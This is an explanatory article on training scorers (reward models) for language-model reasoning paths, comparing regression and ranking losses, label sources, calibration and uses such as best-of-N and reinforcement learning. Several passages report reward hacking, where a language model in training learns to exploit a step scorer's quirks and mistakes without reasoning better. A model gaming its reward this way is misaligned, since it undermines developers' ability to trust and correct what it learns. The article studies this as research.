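# Combining regression and ranking to score reasoning paths

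## What is a reasoning-path score, and how is a model trained to give one?

Reasoning-path scoring is a way of judging the step-by-step solutions that large language models write. These models tend to do better on mathematics and data analysis problems when they write intermediate steps before the answer. The chain of steps from the problem to the answer is called a *reasoning path*, or trajectory. A model chooses its words partly at random, so it can write many different paths for one problem, some of which will be wrong. A second model, the *scorer*, reads each path and gives it a number. Software can then keep the path with the highest score, extend a promising one, or use the score as a reward to train the first model further.

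Researchers also call the scorer a reward model or a verifier. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) defines it as a function with adjustable parameters that takes the problem, the written steps and any extra context, and returns a number for the quality of the reasoning. Developers usually build one from a language model by replacing the layer that predicts the next word with a small layer that outputs a single value.

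The scorer is trained on paths that already have a label, the *reference score* q. It gives each path a *predicted score* s, and training adjusts its parameters based on s. The two main training objectives are regression and ranking. Regression trains the scorer to bring s close to q, while ranking trains it only to give a better path a higher s than a worse one, whatever the exact values. A hybrid objective combines a term of each kind in one formula.

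### Scores for whole paths and scores for steps

The standard method for scoring whole paths comes from OpenAI's *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021). Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues collected 8,500 grade-school problems, called GSM8K, sampled 100 solutions to each training problem, and marked each solution right or wrong by its final answer alone. They then trained a verifier to predict the mark. Choosing the solution the verifier scored highest among 100 new ones improved results about as much as a thirtyfold increase in the size of the language model.

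This kind of scorer, which gives one number for a whole path, is an *outcome reward model*. A *process reward model* gives a number for each step. In *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024), the outcome model estimates the probability that the final answer is correct, while the process model estimates the probability that each step is correct, given the problem and the steps before it.

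Comparing whole paths with a process reward model requires combining its step scores into one number. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) multiplies them, which gives the probability that every step is correct. *Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) takes the lowest. For a path whose three steps score 0.9, 0.9 and 0.5, the product is 0.405 and the minimum is 0.5. The product shrinks with each step that scores below 1, so it penalizes long paths, while the minimum depends only on the weakest step. Neither rule is always best, and according to Liu and colleagues, the right choice may depend on the scorer.

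Early evidence was mixed on whether scoring steps works better than scoring outcomes. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) found almost no difference in final answers on GSM8K. Their fine-tuned model's error rate was 14.8 per cent when an outcome model chose among its solutions and 14.1 per cent when a process model chose. On the harder MATH problems, Lightman and colleagues found a clear advantage for step scores, and their best process model picked a correct solution to 78.2 per cent of the test problems. Their large process and outcome models had learned from different data, which weakens the comparison, but step scores also did better in a smaller experiment where both kinds of model learned from the same solutions.

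### Where reference scores come from

The most direct way to get step labels is to ask people for them. Uesato and colleagues asked annotators to find the first major mistake in a solution, then labelled every step before it correct, and that step and all later ones incorrect. After cleaning, they had 9,856 step labels on 1,560 solutions. Lightman and colleagues collected 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions, with each step marked positive, negative or neutral. Few groups can pay for that many labels, especially in fields where the annotators must be specialists.

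If a problem has a known answer, a program can compare it with the last line of the path and assign 1 for a match or 0 otherwise. This check takes little compute, but it also gives a 1 to paths that reach the right answer by bad reasoning. A *teacher model*, usually a larger one, can grade the reasoning itself. In *Reason Only When Needed* (Xue, Wang and colleagues, 2026), whose scorer combines regression with ranking, the reference score is between 0 and 1 and can come from either a human annotator or a teacher model.

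*Monte Carlo rollouts* turn a cheap answer check into labels for single steps. Wang and colleagues cut a solution off after a given step, had a language model finish it eight times, and checked the eight answers. If five of them are right, the step's estimated value is

q = 5 / 8 = 0.625

This is their soft estimate. Their hard estimate is 1 if any continuation reaches the right answer and 0 if none does, so the same step would get a 1, and so would a step that succeeds only once in eight tries. The approach is still in use. *MedCoast* (2026), a system for biomedical questions, computes the share of correct endings below each step in a tree of partial solutions and combines it with a measure of how close the nearest correct ending is.

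*Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) objects that rollouts take a lot of computation and that the labels they produce may not reflect whether a step is correct. Part of that mismatch is chance, since eight samples give only a rough estimate. The rest arises because a human label of the kind in Lightman's dataset records whether a step is sound, while a rollout label records how often one particular model reaches the correct answer from that step. A sound step gets a low value if it leads to a calculation the model usually gets wrong.

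### The loss functions

Suppose a train covers 150 km in 2.5 hours, and the problem is to find how far it goes in 4 hours at the same speed. A language model writes four paths, and a teacher model rates them. The last column shows a scorer's predictions partway through training.

| Path | What it does | q | s |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Finds 60 km/h, multiplies by 4, answers 240 km | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| B | Answers 240 km but never shows where the speed comes from | 0.6 | 0.6 |
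| C | Finds 60 km/h, then slips and answers 260 km | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| D | Multiplies 150 by 4 and answers 600 km | 0.1 | 0.2 |

A *loss* is a number that measures how far the predictions are from what the developers want, and training consists of changing the scorer's parameters so that the loss falls. *Pointwise* losses look at one path at a time. The simplest is the squared error:

loss = (s − q)²

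The loss is the square of the error, so doubling the error quadruples the loss. For path A, the loss is (0.7 − 0.9)² = 0.04.

The *Huber loss* treats small and large misses differently, with a threshold δ between them:

loss = ½(s − q)² if |s − q| < δ, and δ|s − q| − ½δ² otherwise

The loss behaves like squared error when the error is below the threshold δ and grows linearly above it, so a badly wrong label affects the scorer less than it would under squared error. With δ = 0.1, the loss for path A is 0.015, compared with 0.02 for half the squared error.

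*Cross-entropy* reads the predicted score as a probability:

loss = −[q ln s + (1 − q) ln(1 − s)]

The loss is large when the scorer gives little probability to the labelled outcome. With a hard label, q is 0 or 1 and only one of the two terms remains. An answer check would give A and B a 1 and C and D a 0, so A's loss would be −ln 0.7, or about 0.36. With a soft label, q can be any value in between. If the label is the teacher's 0.9, A's loss is 0.44, and its minimum is 0.33, at s = 0.9. Soft cross-entropy therefore pulls the score towards q, just as squared error does. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) lists the two as the usual pointwise choices for step scorers. Wang and colleagues used hard labels because a language model can learn them as two special words, with no change to its architecture.

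A *ranking* loss depends on how the scores of two or more paths compare. The commonest is the *Bradley–Terry loss*, named after a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. For a pair in which A is the better path,

loss = −ln σ(s(A) − s(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The logistic function σ turns A's lead into the probability that a judge prefers A, and the loss is small when that probability is high. Here the lead is 0.1, the probability is 0.525 and the loss is 0.64. Lambert points out in *Reward Modeling* that adding the same constant to every score doesn't affect the result, because the formula uses only the differences between scores. His version also puts no limits on the scores. If scores must lie between 0 and 1, the lead is at most 1 and the probability at most about 0.73.

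The *hinge loss* asks for a lead of a set size, the margin m:

loss = max(0, m − (s(A) − s(B)))

The ranking loss equals the missing part of the margin, and it is zero once the better path leads by at least m. With m = 0.2, the loss for the pair A and B is 0.1. For A and D, where the lead is 0.5, the loss is zero, so it doesn't push their scores further apart.

A *listwise* loss takes in the whole order at once. The version that Lambert describes uses the Plackett–Luce model, which treats a ranking as a series of picks: the best path out of four, then the next best out of the remaining three, and so on. Writing e(A) for e raised to the power s(A), the probability of the order A, B, C, D is

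P = e(A) / [e(A) + e(B) + e(C) + e(D)] × e(B) / [e(B) + e(C) + e(D)] × e(C) / [e(C) + e(D)]

and the loss is −ln P. The scorer's predictions give P ≈ 0.068 and a loss of 2.69. Four equal scores would give each of the 24 possible orders a probability of 0.042. With only two paths the formula becomes Bradley–Terry again.

The two families also need different labels. A ranking loss needs only an order, which we can always get from reference scores; the four in the table yield six pairs. Squared error needs a reference score as its target, so it can't be used when an annotator says only that A is better than B.

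### What a score is for

In *best-of-N* selection, a language model writes N paths and the software keeps the one with the highest score. Cobbe and colleagues found that raising N improved results up to about 400 solutions per problem, then made them worse. They suspected that a larger pool was more likely to contain wrong solutions that the verifier scored highly.

Step scores make it possible to *prune* a search before any path is finished. A beam search, for instance, extends several partial paths by one step, keeps a fixed number of the highest-scoring ones and drops the rest. *SCPRM* (2026) scores reasoning paths for questions about knowledge graphs (databases of linked facts). Its loss includes a term that widens the gap between the scores of good and bad paths at the first faulty step, so that the search can drop the bad path there.

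A system can also use the score to decide whether to *stop or use more computation*. If the best path so far clears a threshold, the system answers; if none does, it can sample more paths or decline to answer. When Uesato and colleagues let their system decline 30 per cent of questions, its error rate fell from just under 13 per cent to 2.7 per cent. A fixed threshold makes sense only if a given score means much the same on every problem, which best-of-N does not require.

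The last use is as a *reward in reinforcement learning*, which trains a language model to write what scores well. Wang and colleagues rewarded a 7-billion-parameter model, Mistral-7B, after each step and raised its accuracy on GSM8K from 77.9 to 84.1 per cent; an outcome scorer's reward at the end of the path raised it to 81.8. *Rewarding the Scientific Process* (2026) also reports better results from step rewards than from outcome-only rewards for agents that analyse data. Reinforcement learning is also the most demanding use of a scorer, because the language model is trained on the scorer's mistakes as well as its good judgements. *VeriGate* (2026) warns that a model can learn to exploit quirks of a step scorer without reasoning any better, and advises against naively relying on such scores as the main reward.

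*Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) argues for doing without a learned scorer in training where a program can check the work, because a learned judge of steps is opaque and can be gamed, while a programmatic check involves no prediction and needs no step labels. But a check on final answers does not test the reasoning. When Uesato and colleagues trained models directly on final-answer correctness, at least 12.4 per cent of the correctly answered problems still had a faulty step in the solution, compared with 3.8 per cent for their best process-based method. Even in mathematics, there is also no answer key once a system is in use.

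Many fields have no answer key. Lightman and colleagues expected easily checked answers to become rare in more complex domains. Medical notes are one example, since no program can check a doctor's note against a single correct version. *Process-Supervised Reward Models for Verifying Clinical Note Generation* (2024) trains a step scorer to choose among notes drafted by a language model. In one draft, the language model made up a treatment plan of ibuprofen, an ice pack and a neck brace, and the scorer gave that line a score of 0.0067.

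## What does regression do well, and what does ranking do well?

One scorer can do better than another on regression but worse on ranking. The table below shows the four solutions of the train problem again, with predictions from two new scorers, X and Y.

| Path | q | Scorer X | Scorer Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.72 | 0.40 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| D | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.05 |

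Scorer X stays close to the reference scores. Its squared errors are 0.04, 0.0144, 0 and 0, which average 0.0136. But it picks the wrong path in best-of-N selection. It scores B at 0.72 and A at 0.70, so the software keeps B, the solution that never shows where the speed comes from. Scorer Y puts all four paths in the right order, although its mean squared error is 0.061, more than four times as large as X's. But if a system accepts only paths above a cut-off of 0.55, Y's scores rule out every path, including A, which the teacher model rated 0.9.

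A formula from Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, separates these two kinds of error. For one problem, write e = s − q for the error on a path and ē for the average error over all its paths. Then

mean squared error = average of (e − ē)² + ē²

The first term measures errors in the gaps between the paths' scores, and the second measures the error in their overall level. The terms are 0.0132 and 0.0004 for X, and about 0.015 and 0.045 for Y. Almost all of Y's extra error is in the level, because its scores are 0.21 too low on average. If we add 0.21 to each of Y's scores, A and B pass the cut-off and C and D fail, as they would with the reference scores.

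A small error in the gaps does not guarantee the right order. X's error is slightly smaller than Y's, but X swaps A and B because it scores A 0.2 too low and B 0.12 too high.

### What a fixed scale allows

Regression sets the level of the scores as well as the gaps between them, so one cut-off can serve every problem.

A fixed level also helps a system decide how many paths to sample. Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025), in *Know What You Don't Know*, start from the probability p that one sampled path reaches the right answer. If the samples are independent, n of them all fail with probability (1 − p)^n. To get at least one right answer with probability C, the system needs

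n ≥ ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p)

For a 99 per cent chance of at least one right answer (C = 0.99), a problem with p = 0.7 needs 4 samples and one with p = 0.2 needs 21. If a scorer estimates p as 0.7 when it is actually 0.2, the system stops after 4 samples and has only a 59 per cent chance of a right answer among them. Even a perfectly accurate ranking of the paths does not give the value of p.

Filtering training data also needs a common scale, because it compares paths from many different problems. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested this on HelpSteer, a set of chatbot answers that people rated for helpfulness from 0 to 4. They trained small scorers both with the full squared error and with the level term removed, pooled the answers to 1,123 new prompts, and kept the 30 per cent with the highest scores. At the larger model size, 1.7 billion parameters, the scorer without the level term ordered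 slightly more pairs correctly within a prompt (76.1 per cent against 75.3), but the answers selected by the full version were rated 0.118 points higher on average. A control version, whose level targets came from the wrong prompts, also did worse than the full one. Because these are chat answers, the result is only indirect evidence about reasoning paths, but the arithmetic of pooling is the same for both.

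### Soft labels and hard labels

Regression can also use labels that record a degree of success, such as soft rollout labels. The choice between soft and hard labels changes what the score means. Suppose each continuation from a step succeeds independently with probability p, and the step gets a hard label of 1 if any of eight continuations succeeds. The label is then 1 with probability 1 − (1 − p)^8, which is 0.83 for p = 0.2 and 0.34 for p = 0.05. Cross-entropy training teaches the scorer to predict this probability, so even after perfect training, the score can be far higher than the chance that a single continuation will succeed. A soft label has an expected value of p, so the same training teaches the scorer to predict p.

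*SCOPE* (2025) fits soft labels with squared error and hard labels with cross-entropy. Ma, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *From Static to Dynamic*, use cross-entropy for soft labels as well. Their method, adaptive Monte Carlo search, tries to make each label more accurate for the same amount of computation:

1. A language model writes six continuations of a partial path.
2. The software sorts them into three clusters by their length and by the model's confidence in its own words.
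3. It keeps sampling where the success rate is least certain, up to 32 continuations in all, and stops early if the estimate settles.
4. The label is the average success rate of the clusters, weighted by their size.

The paper argues that soft labels also make training steadier, because an uncertain label near 0.5 produces a weaker gradient, the signal that adjusts the scorer. This holds only when the score is also near 0.5, as it is early in training. The gradient of cross-entropy with respect to the scorer's raw output, before the logistic function, is s − q, where s is the score and q is the label. Once the scorer gives a step 0.95, a label of 0.5 produces a gradient of 0.45, which lowers the score. A label of 0.5 also need not be uncertain, since 16 successes in 32 tries is fairly good evidence that the chance of success is about one half.

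With the resulting scorer, the language model GLM-4-9B scored 76.2 per cent on MATH500, a set of 500 problems drawn from MATH, which was higher than with the other scorers tested. Those scorers were trained on different data, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of soft labels. The paper also lists MATH500 as a source of its training problems, which makes the result less informative.

Researchers disagree about whether soft labels make a better scorer. *MM-PRM* (2025), a scorer for mathematics problems with images, uses them because a correct step in a hard problem may have a low success rate, and a hard threshold could mark it as wrong. In the tests reported in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), soft and hard labels did about equally well on unfiltered data, but hard labels did substantially better once the researchers had filtered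 out unreliable examples. They think this happened because eight continuations give only a rough estimate of a step's success rate, and because many correct steps had soft labels below 1, which made them harder to distinguish from incorrect steps.

Both accounts can be true, because the better label depends on the task. A system that sets a sampling budget needs an estimate of how likely the model is to finish the problem. If the task is to find the faulty step, some of the information in that estimate is noise.

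### Are process reward models calibrated?

A calibrated scorer gives 0.7 to steps from which about 70 per cent of continuations succeed. The usual measure of calibration is the *expected calibration error*. To compute it, researchers sort the predictions into bins by score, take the difference between the average score and the success rate in each bin, and average the differences, weighting each bin by the number of predictions in it.

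Park and colleagues ran this test on process reward models, using solutions from six language models and estimating the true success rates with rollouts. Their main scorer was Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, which they chose because it was the strongest small open model of this kind on an earlier benchmark. On MATH500, its calibration error ranged from 0.10 for solutions by Qwen-2.5-7B to 0.28 for solutions by the much weaker Llama-3.2-1B. On problems from the AIME, a harder mathematics competition, it ranged from 0.24 to 0.51. The errors were mostly overestimates.

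One cause is that the chance of success depends on which language model will continue the solution, and the scorer does not receive that information. A strong model may be able to finish a partial proof that a weak model can't. Model weakness doesn't fully explain the errors, since the two largest on the AIME problems were for the distilled DeepSeek-R1 models, which are both stronger than Llama-3.2-1B.

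This overconfidence lowers accuracy when the score determines how many samples to draw. Park and colleagues used their formula to choose that number, up to a maximum of 64 per problem. With the original scores, the system drew about one sample per MATH500 problem, and Llama-3.2-1B solved 22.8 per cent of them, compared with 47.6 per cent when it used all 64. After recalibration, it solved 46.2 per cent with 64 per cent of the maximum. Qwen-2.5-7B with recalibrated scores solved 83.7 per cent using 23 per cent of the maximum, compared with 85.4 per cent using all 64 samples. On AIME, recalibration saved few samples, because the formula chose over 90 per cent of the maximum for every model.

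The scorer was recalibrated by retraining its output to predict several quantiles of the success rate. The system then used the 10 per cent quantile, a cautious estimate, to choose the number of samples. Simpler corrections, such as temperature scaling, worked less well, especially on AIME, because they rescale all the scores by one rule, while the size of the overestimate varied from case to case.

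*Distributional Process Reward Models* (Ma, Hadfield-Menell and Greenewald, 2026) describes current process reward models as often poorly calibrated and optimistic. It also notes that quantiles fitted separately can cross, so that the estimate for a higher quantile falls below the estimate for a lower one. The paper's method uses optimal transport (a way of mapping one probability distribution onto another) to learn the whole quantile curve at once and prevent crossings. It substantially improved calibration for scorers that already ranked reliably.

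That condition matters because calibration alone doesn't make a scorer useful. A scorer that gave every path the average success rate would be perfectly calibrated but could not rank them. Llama-3.2-1B solves AIME problems only 0.4 per cent of the time, so the recalibrated error of 0.004 for its solutions is less impressive than it looks, because giving nearly all of them a score close to zero would achieve much the same.

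### Where regression goes wrong

Regression treats the reference score as a measurement, but human ratings are a poor measurement if raters use the scale differently. Suppose one annotator rates path B at 0.6, and a second, who rates everything 0.4 lower than the first, sees only path A and rates it at 0.5. Squared error then trains the scorer to prefer B, although both annotators would have preferred A. HelpSteer can have this problem because only one annotator rated each answer. If a single annotator compares A with B, any personal offset cancels out. *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work to support the view that pairwise preferences are more reliable than absolute scores.

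Regression with squared error is also sensitive to outliers. If the teacher model mistakenly rates path D at 0.9 and the scorer gives it 0.2, the loss on that path is 0.49. The total loss over the four paths in the original example would then be 0.54, so the one bad label accounts for about nine-tenths of it. The Huber loss limits this effect. With δ = 0.1, the gradient on D is no larger than the gradient on A, whose error is 0.2.

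Finally, regression can greatly reduce its loss without learning how to order the paths within a problem. For example, an easy problem might have two paths worth 0.95 and 0.85, and a hard one two paths worth 0.15 and 0.05. A scorer that gives both easy paths 0.9 and both hard paths 0.1 has a mean squared error of 0.0025, compared with 0.1625 for a constant guess of 0.5. Separating the easy problem from the hard one removes 98 per cent of the error, but the two paths within each problem still get the same score, so the scorer can't rank them.

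Rollout labels mix the quality of a step with the difficulty of the problem. *GenPRM* (2025) separates the two by dividing the success rate after a step by the rate before it. A step that leaves the success rate on a hard problem at 0.2 has a ratio of 1, while a step that lowers the rate on an easy problem from 0.9 to 0.45 has a ratio of 0.5. The second step would rank higher on raw success rate. The ratio is a better measure of the step, but it doesn't give the chance of success, which a stopping rule needs.

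It is less clear how much ordering ability regression loses by learning difficulty. In the HelpSteer experiment, removing the level term improved pair accuracy by only 0.8 percentage points. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski repeated the experiment on pairs from a later dataset, HelpSteer2, the version with the level term ordered more pairs correctly, 68.1 per cent against 65.0. Learning the level may therefore help a scorer recognize good answers in general.

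### Why ranking ignores a constant

Lambert's point about adding a constant follows from the Bradley–Terry formula. If all the paths for one problem gain the same number c, the loss for any pair becomes

−ln σ([s(A) + c] − [s(B) + c]) = −ln σ(s(A) − s(B))

The constant cancels, as it does in the hinge loss and in the Plackett–Luce loss, where it multiplies the numerator and denominator of every fraction by exp(c). It can therefore differ from problem to problem without changing the total loss. Under squared error, the loss becomes the average of (e − ē)², plus (ē + c)², which is smallest when c = −ē. Regression, unlike ranking, therefore favors a particular score level for each problem.

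For each pair, the gradient of the Bradley–Terry loss pushes the better path's score up and the worse path's score down equally, so nothing in the loss moves the pair's average score.

A ranking loss ignores the overall level of the scores, which suits best-of-N selection because the candidates all belong to one problem. Park and colleagues note that selection doesn't require calibration, since any transformation that preserves the order of the scores leads to the same choice. Scorer Y from the start of the section would select the right path every time, and a ranking loss would not penalize the error in its level.

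Ranking also suits comparative labels from people, who may find it easier to say which of two solutions is better than to score either one. But Fang, Lin and colleagues (2025) point out in *ChARM*, a scorer for role-play chatbots, that the plain Bradley–Terry loss ignores how large the difference in quality is. In the train example, it treats A against D the same as B against C, although the reference scores differ by 0.8 in the first pair and 0.1 in the second.

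### What ranking costs

A scorer trained only on comparisons has no fixed zero. It may give the best path of one problem a 3 and the worst path of another a 5, and no pair in the training data would correct it. Under Bradley–Terry, the difference between two scores gives the odds that a judge prefers one path to the other. But two bad paths can differ as much as two good ones, so the difference doesn't show whether either path is good.

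In practice the levels carry information. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski took six reward models for chatbots and subtracted from each score the average score of other answers to the same prompt. This removed differences in level between prompts but kept the order within each prompt. With the adjusted scores, the average helpfulness of answers selected from the whole pool fell for all six models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points. The three models with pairwise training lost 0.15, 0.26 and 0.33 points.

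A likely reason is that a scorer uses one network for all prompts, so the features it learns from comparisons within prompts also affect how its scores differ between prompts. The loss doesn't control this effect. The three pairwise models also lost 0.43 to 0.48 points of quality by taking too many answers from some prompts and too few from others, compared with 0.36 to 0.42 for the three models trained on ratings. The models differ in other ways too, so this gap is only suggestive.

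Ranking handles ties awkwardly. In the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that A beats B and the probability that B beats A add up to 1, so a tie has no probability. Developers can count a tie as half a win for each path, which makes the loss smallest when the scores are equal, or they can discard it. Discarding ties loses information about how good the tied answers are. In the HelpSteer test set, 57 of 378 prompts had four answers with the same rating. With ties discarded, four such answers give no pairs whether they are all excellent or all useless, yet a system that selects across prompts should treat the two cases very differently.

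An answer check creates the same problem on a larger scale, because its only labels are 0 and 1 and a pair needs one of each. If each path is right with probability p, a set of four has no usable pair with probability p⁴ + (1 − p)⁴. That is 12.5 per cent for p = 0.5, but 66 per cent for an easy problem with p = 0.9 and 81 per cent for a hard one with p = 0.05. Ranking therefore makes little use of very easy and very hard problems, from which a scorer could learn to recognise near-certain success or failure, whereas cross-entropy can use every path.

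Soft rollout labels supply more pairs, but many of them may be spurious. If two steps both have a true success rate of 0.5 and each gets eight continuations, their estimated success rates will differ about 80 per cent of the time. A developer who turns every difference into a pair would train the scorer on random orderings of equally good steps.

Zhang and colleagues found another way to get pairs, using only paths with correct answers. They had a language model compare the quality of the reasoning, including whether it stayed on the problem and avoided repetition. They presented each pair in both orders, repeated the comparison, and kept only consistent judgements that were not ties. They then trained a Bradley–Terry scorer on the resulting 103,000 pairs. Using it to choose among paths at test time improved results by up to 19.3 per cent, which suggests that comparisons among correct solutions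 contain a useful signal. But such a scorer is not trained on paths with wrong answers, and its scores have no built-in threshold for rejecting a path.

The last drawback is that Bradley–Terry training keeps pushing scores apart when every label for a pair agrees. The gradient on a lead of size Δ is 1 − σ(Δ), which shrinks as the lead grows but never reaches zero. Widening the lead therefore always reduces the loss, from 0.127 at a lead of 2 to 0.007 at a lead of 5. If judges preferred A only 80 per cent of the time, the loss would have a minimum at a lead of ln(0.8 / 0.2), or about 1.39. When the labels all agree, the size of the lead depends partly on how long training lasted, so it is a poor guide to how much better A is. The hinge loss avoids this because it falls to zero once the lead reaches the margin.

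### Matching the objective to the use

Ranking fits best-of-N more directly than regression does. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that a scorer with a perfect order is always optimal for best-of-N. Which objective produces the better order from real data still has to be tested by experiment. A standard pairwise loss doesn't match best-of-N exactly, because it also trains the scorer to order pairs such as C and D, neither of which the software should choose.

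A beam search that always prunes to eight partial paths needs only their order. If the number kept can vary, the search also needs to know how promising each path is, so the actual values of the scores matter. Park and colleagues tried a variable number on MATH500, using their recalibrated scores. For one distilled DeepSeek-R1 model, accuracy rose from 82.8 to 84.6 per cent with a third of the computation. For Llama-3.2-1B, computation fell by only a tenth, and accuracy fell from 53.6 to 51.8 per cent.

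Deciding when to stop or whether to decline to answer requires an absolute score, which favours regression. A ranking scorer could also work if someone recalibrated it on paths with known outcomes, but this would again require pointwise labels.

In reinforcement learning, as in ranking, the level of the rewards doesn't matter, but the gaps between them do. Adding a constant to all the rewards for one problem raises the expected reward of every possible policy (the language model in training) by the same amount, so the best policy stays the same. The gaps matter because training raises the probability of a path according to how far its reward exceeds the average. If a scorer gives A, B, C and D rewards of 0.53, 0.52, 0.51 and 0.50, the order is perfect, but training changes the language model very little.

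Razin and colleagues make this precise with *reward variance*, the variance of the rewards over the outputs the language model currently writes for a prompt. They prove that raising the expected reward by a given amount takes time at least proportional to the variance to the power −1/3. In the example, the variance is about 650 times smaller than that of the reference scores, so this minimum time is nearly nine times as long, all else equal. Multiplying the rewards by a large number would fix the problem in the example, but it would help less if the scorer's large score differences were all between outputs the language model almost never writes.

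They also prove, for a simplified kind of policy, that a scorer that ranks every output correctly can make progress arbitrarily slow, while one that gives a high reward to one good output and ranks nearly everything else incorrectly can make it fast.

Razin and colleagues ran their experiments on chat prompts with a 2.8-billion-parameter language model. They used an existing reward model, ArmoRM, in place of the true reward and trained five Bradley–Terry scorers to imitate it. They made a sixth scorer by compressing ArmoRM's scores without changing their order. The figures below were calculated after all rewards were put on the same scale.

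| Reward | Variance | Share of pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| Five Bradley–Terry scorers | 0.31 to 0.63 | 59 to 66% |
| ArmoRM with squeezed scores | 0.11 | 100% |
| ArmoRM itself | 0.26 | 100% |

The pairs here are outputs of the language model before reinforcement learning. Training with the squeezed scores raised the true reward much more slowly than training with the less accurate scorers. Across the scorers, the improvement after one pass through the training prompts had a correlation of 0.83 with variance and −0.28 with accuracy on these outputs. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, 0.94. With only half a dozen scorers, the exact values mean little, but the experiment shows that ordering outputs perfectly is not enough to raise the true reward quickly.

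For the first couple of passes, one of the learned scorers did better than ArmoRM. The tendency of Bradley–Terry scores to spread may have helped, although the experiment didn't test that explanation. In longer training with an imperfect scorer, however, the true reward levelled off sooner and could fall, because the language model had begun to exploit the scorer's mistakes.

Regression doesn't guarantee enough variance either. If a strong model's paths all have reference scores between 0.93 and 0.97, an accurate regression scorer will reproduce those narrow gaps. The same scorer might separate a weaker model's paths very well. Similarly, when Razin and colleagues used four public reward models to train several language models, which reward model gave the best result depended on the language model.

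## Which objective wins when both are tried on the same data?

Ranking matches best-of-N selection in theory, but a developer still needs to know which loss produces the better scorer from a given set of labels. The most direct evidence comes from experiments that change only the loss and keep the paths, labels and model the same, and their results conflict.

"Pointwise" training includes both regression to a value, such as a success rate of 0.625, and classification, which predicts a 0 or a 1, so a win for ranking over classification is not evidence about regression. Results also depend on the metric. Best-of-N accuracy and the share of pairs in the right order depend only on the order of the scores, which is all a ranking loss trains. They don't measure whether pointwise training gets the level of the scores right.

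### Turning values into pairs

The best-known comparison of ranking with true regression comes from rStar-Math, a 2025 system by Guan and colleagues. A tree search tries several next steps for a partial solution and gives each one a value based on how often its continuations succeed. Guan and colleagues paired high-valued steps with low-valued ones and trained the scorer on these pairs with a Bradley–Terry loss, rather than fitting it to the values. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Pointwise or Pairwise*, report that training on pairs gave higher accuracy on mathematics problems than regression on the values.

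Noise in the rollout values is one possible reason. Small differences between values are often due to chance, so taking pairs from the two ends of the range keeps only the larger, more reliable differences.

Lee and colleagues tried the same idea on a smaller scale. They ran a tree search on 1,000 problems from American mathematics competitions and recorded a value for each candidate step. A frozen language model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, turned each step into a list of numbers, and a small trainable head turned those numbers into a score. They trained one head on the values with squared error and another on pairs with the Bradley–Terry loss, using the same steps for both. The scores then guided a new search on 100 test problems. With a linear head, the search solved 16 problems after pairwise training and 15 after regression. With a small neural network as the head, it solved 13 and 10.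 Each scorer guided only one search run, so gaps of one and three problems are too small to favour either loss.

In contrast, an older comparison favored soft labels. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision*, the 2024 paper that introduced the OmegaPRM method of collecting rollout labels, compared soft labels, hard labels and pairs, and found that soft labels gave the most accurate scorer. But the metric was accuracy at classifying single steps as right or wrong, which depends on the overall level of the scores as well as their order, and a pairwise loss does not fix that level.

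### Ranking against classification

The clearest recent win for ranking is over classification. *HSRM* (Li and Zhu, 2026) describes a scorer with about 2 million parameters that reads a language model's hidden states at the end of each step, rather than the text of the path. Hidden states are the internal numbers the model computes as it writes. To compare losses, Li and Zhu used 64 paths from Qwen3-1.7B for each training problem, each labeled right or wrong.

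They trained the same network with three losses. The Bradley–Terry loss compares every correct path with every incorrect path for the same problem. ListMLE maximizes the Plackett–Luce probability of a complete order. The third loss is cross-entropy on the 0 or 1 label. In the table, "pairs" is the average share of correct–incorrect pairs that the scorer put in the right order.

| Loss | GSM8K, best of 8 | GSM8K, pairs | MATH-500, best of 8 | MATH-500, pairs |
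|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 85.93% | 71.8% | 66.91% | 62.0% |
| ListMLE | 84.59% | 69.4% | 66.69% | 61.4% |
| Cross-entropy | 83.91% | 68.7% | 66.57% | 58.7% |

On GSM8K, Bradley–Terry leads cross-entropy by two percentage points, or about 17 of the 819 test problems. With either loss, accuracy varied by only about half a point between training runs, so the lead is probably real. The lead is also large compared with the scorer's overall gain. The best simple heuristic Li and Zhu tried reached 83.2 per cent without any training. It picks the path where the language model's uncertainty varied least from word to word. On MATH-500, the differences in best-of-8 accuracy are smaller than the variation between runs. Bradley–Terry still ordered more pairs correctly, but this rarely changed which path came first.

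Bradley–Terry achieved this with less data because it skips any problem whose 64 paths are all right or all wrong. ListMLE is at a disadvantage when the only labels are right and wrong, because it trains the scorer to reproduce an order among the correct paths even though they have no true order.

Both metrics depend only on how the paths are ordered. No version used regression, since the targets were only 0 or 1, with no finer values to fit. The experiment supports ranking over classification for picking one path from a pool.

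Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models*, used a metric that does depend on the level of the scores, the *false-positive rate*, which is the share of faulty steps that a scorer accepts as correct. They argue that step scorers accept too many faulty steps because of their training data. In PRM800K, the step labels that Lightman and colleagues collected, 73.1 per cent of steps are correct, but only 14.2 per cent of whole solutions are. Cross-entropy training on such data can teach a scorer to expect a correct step.

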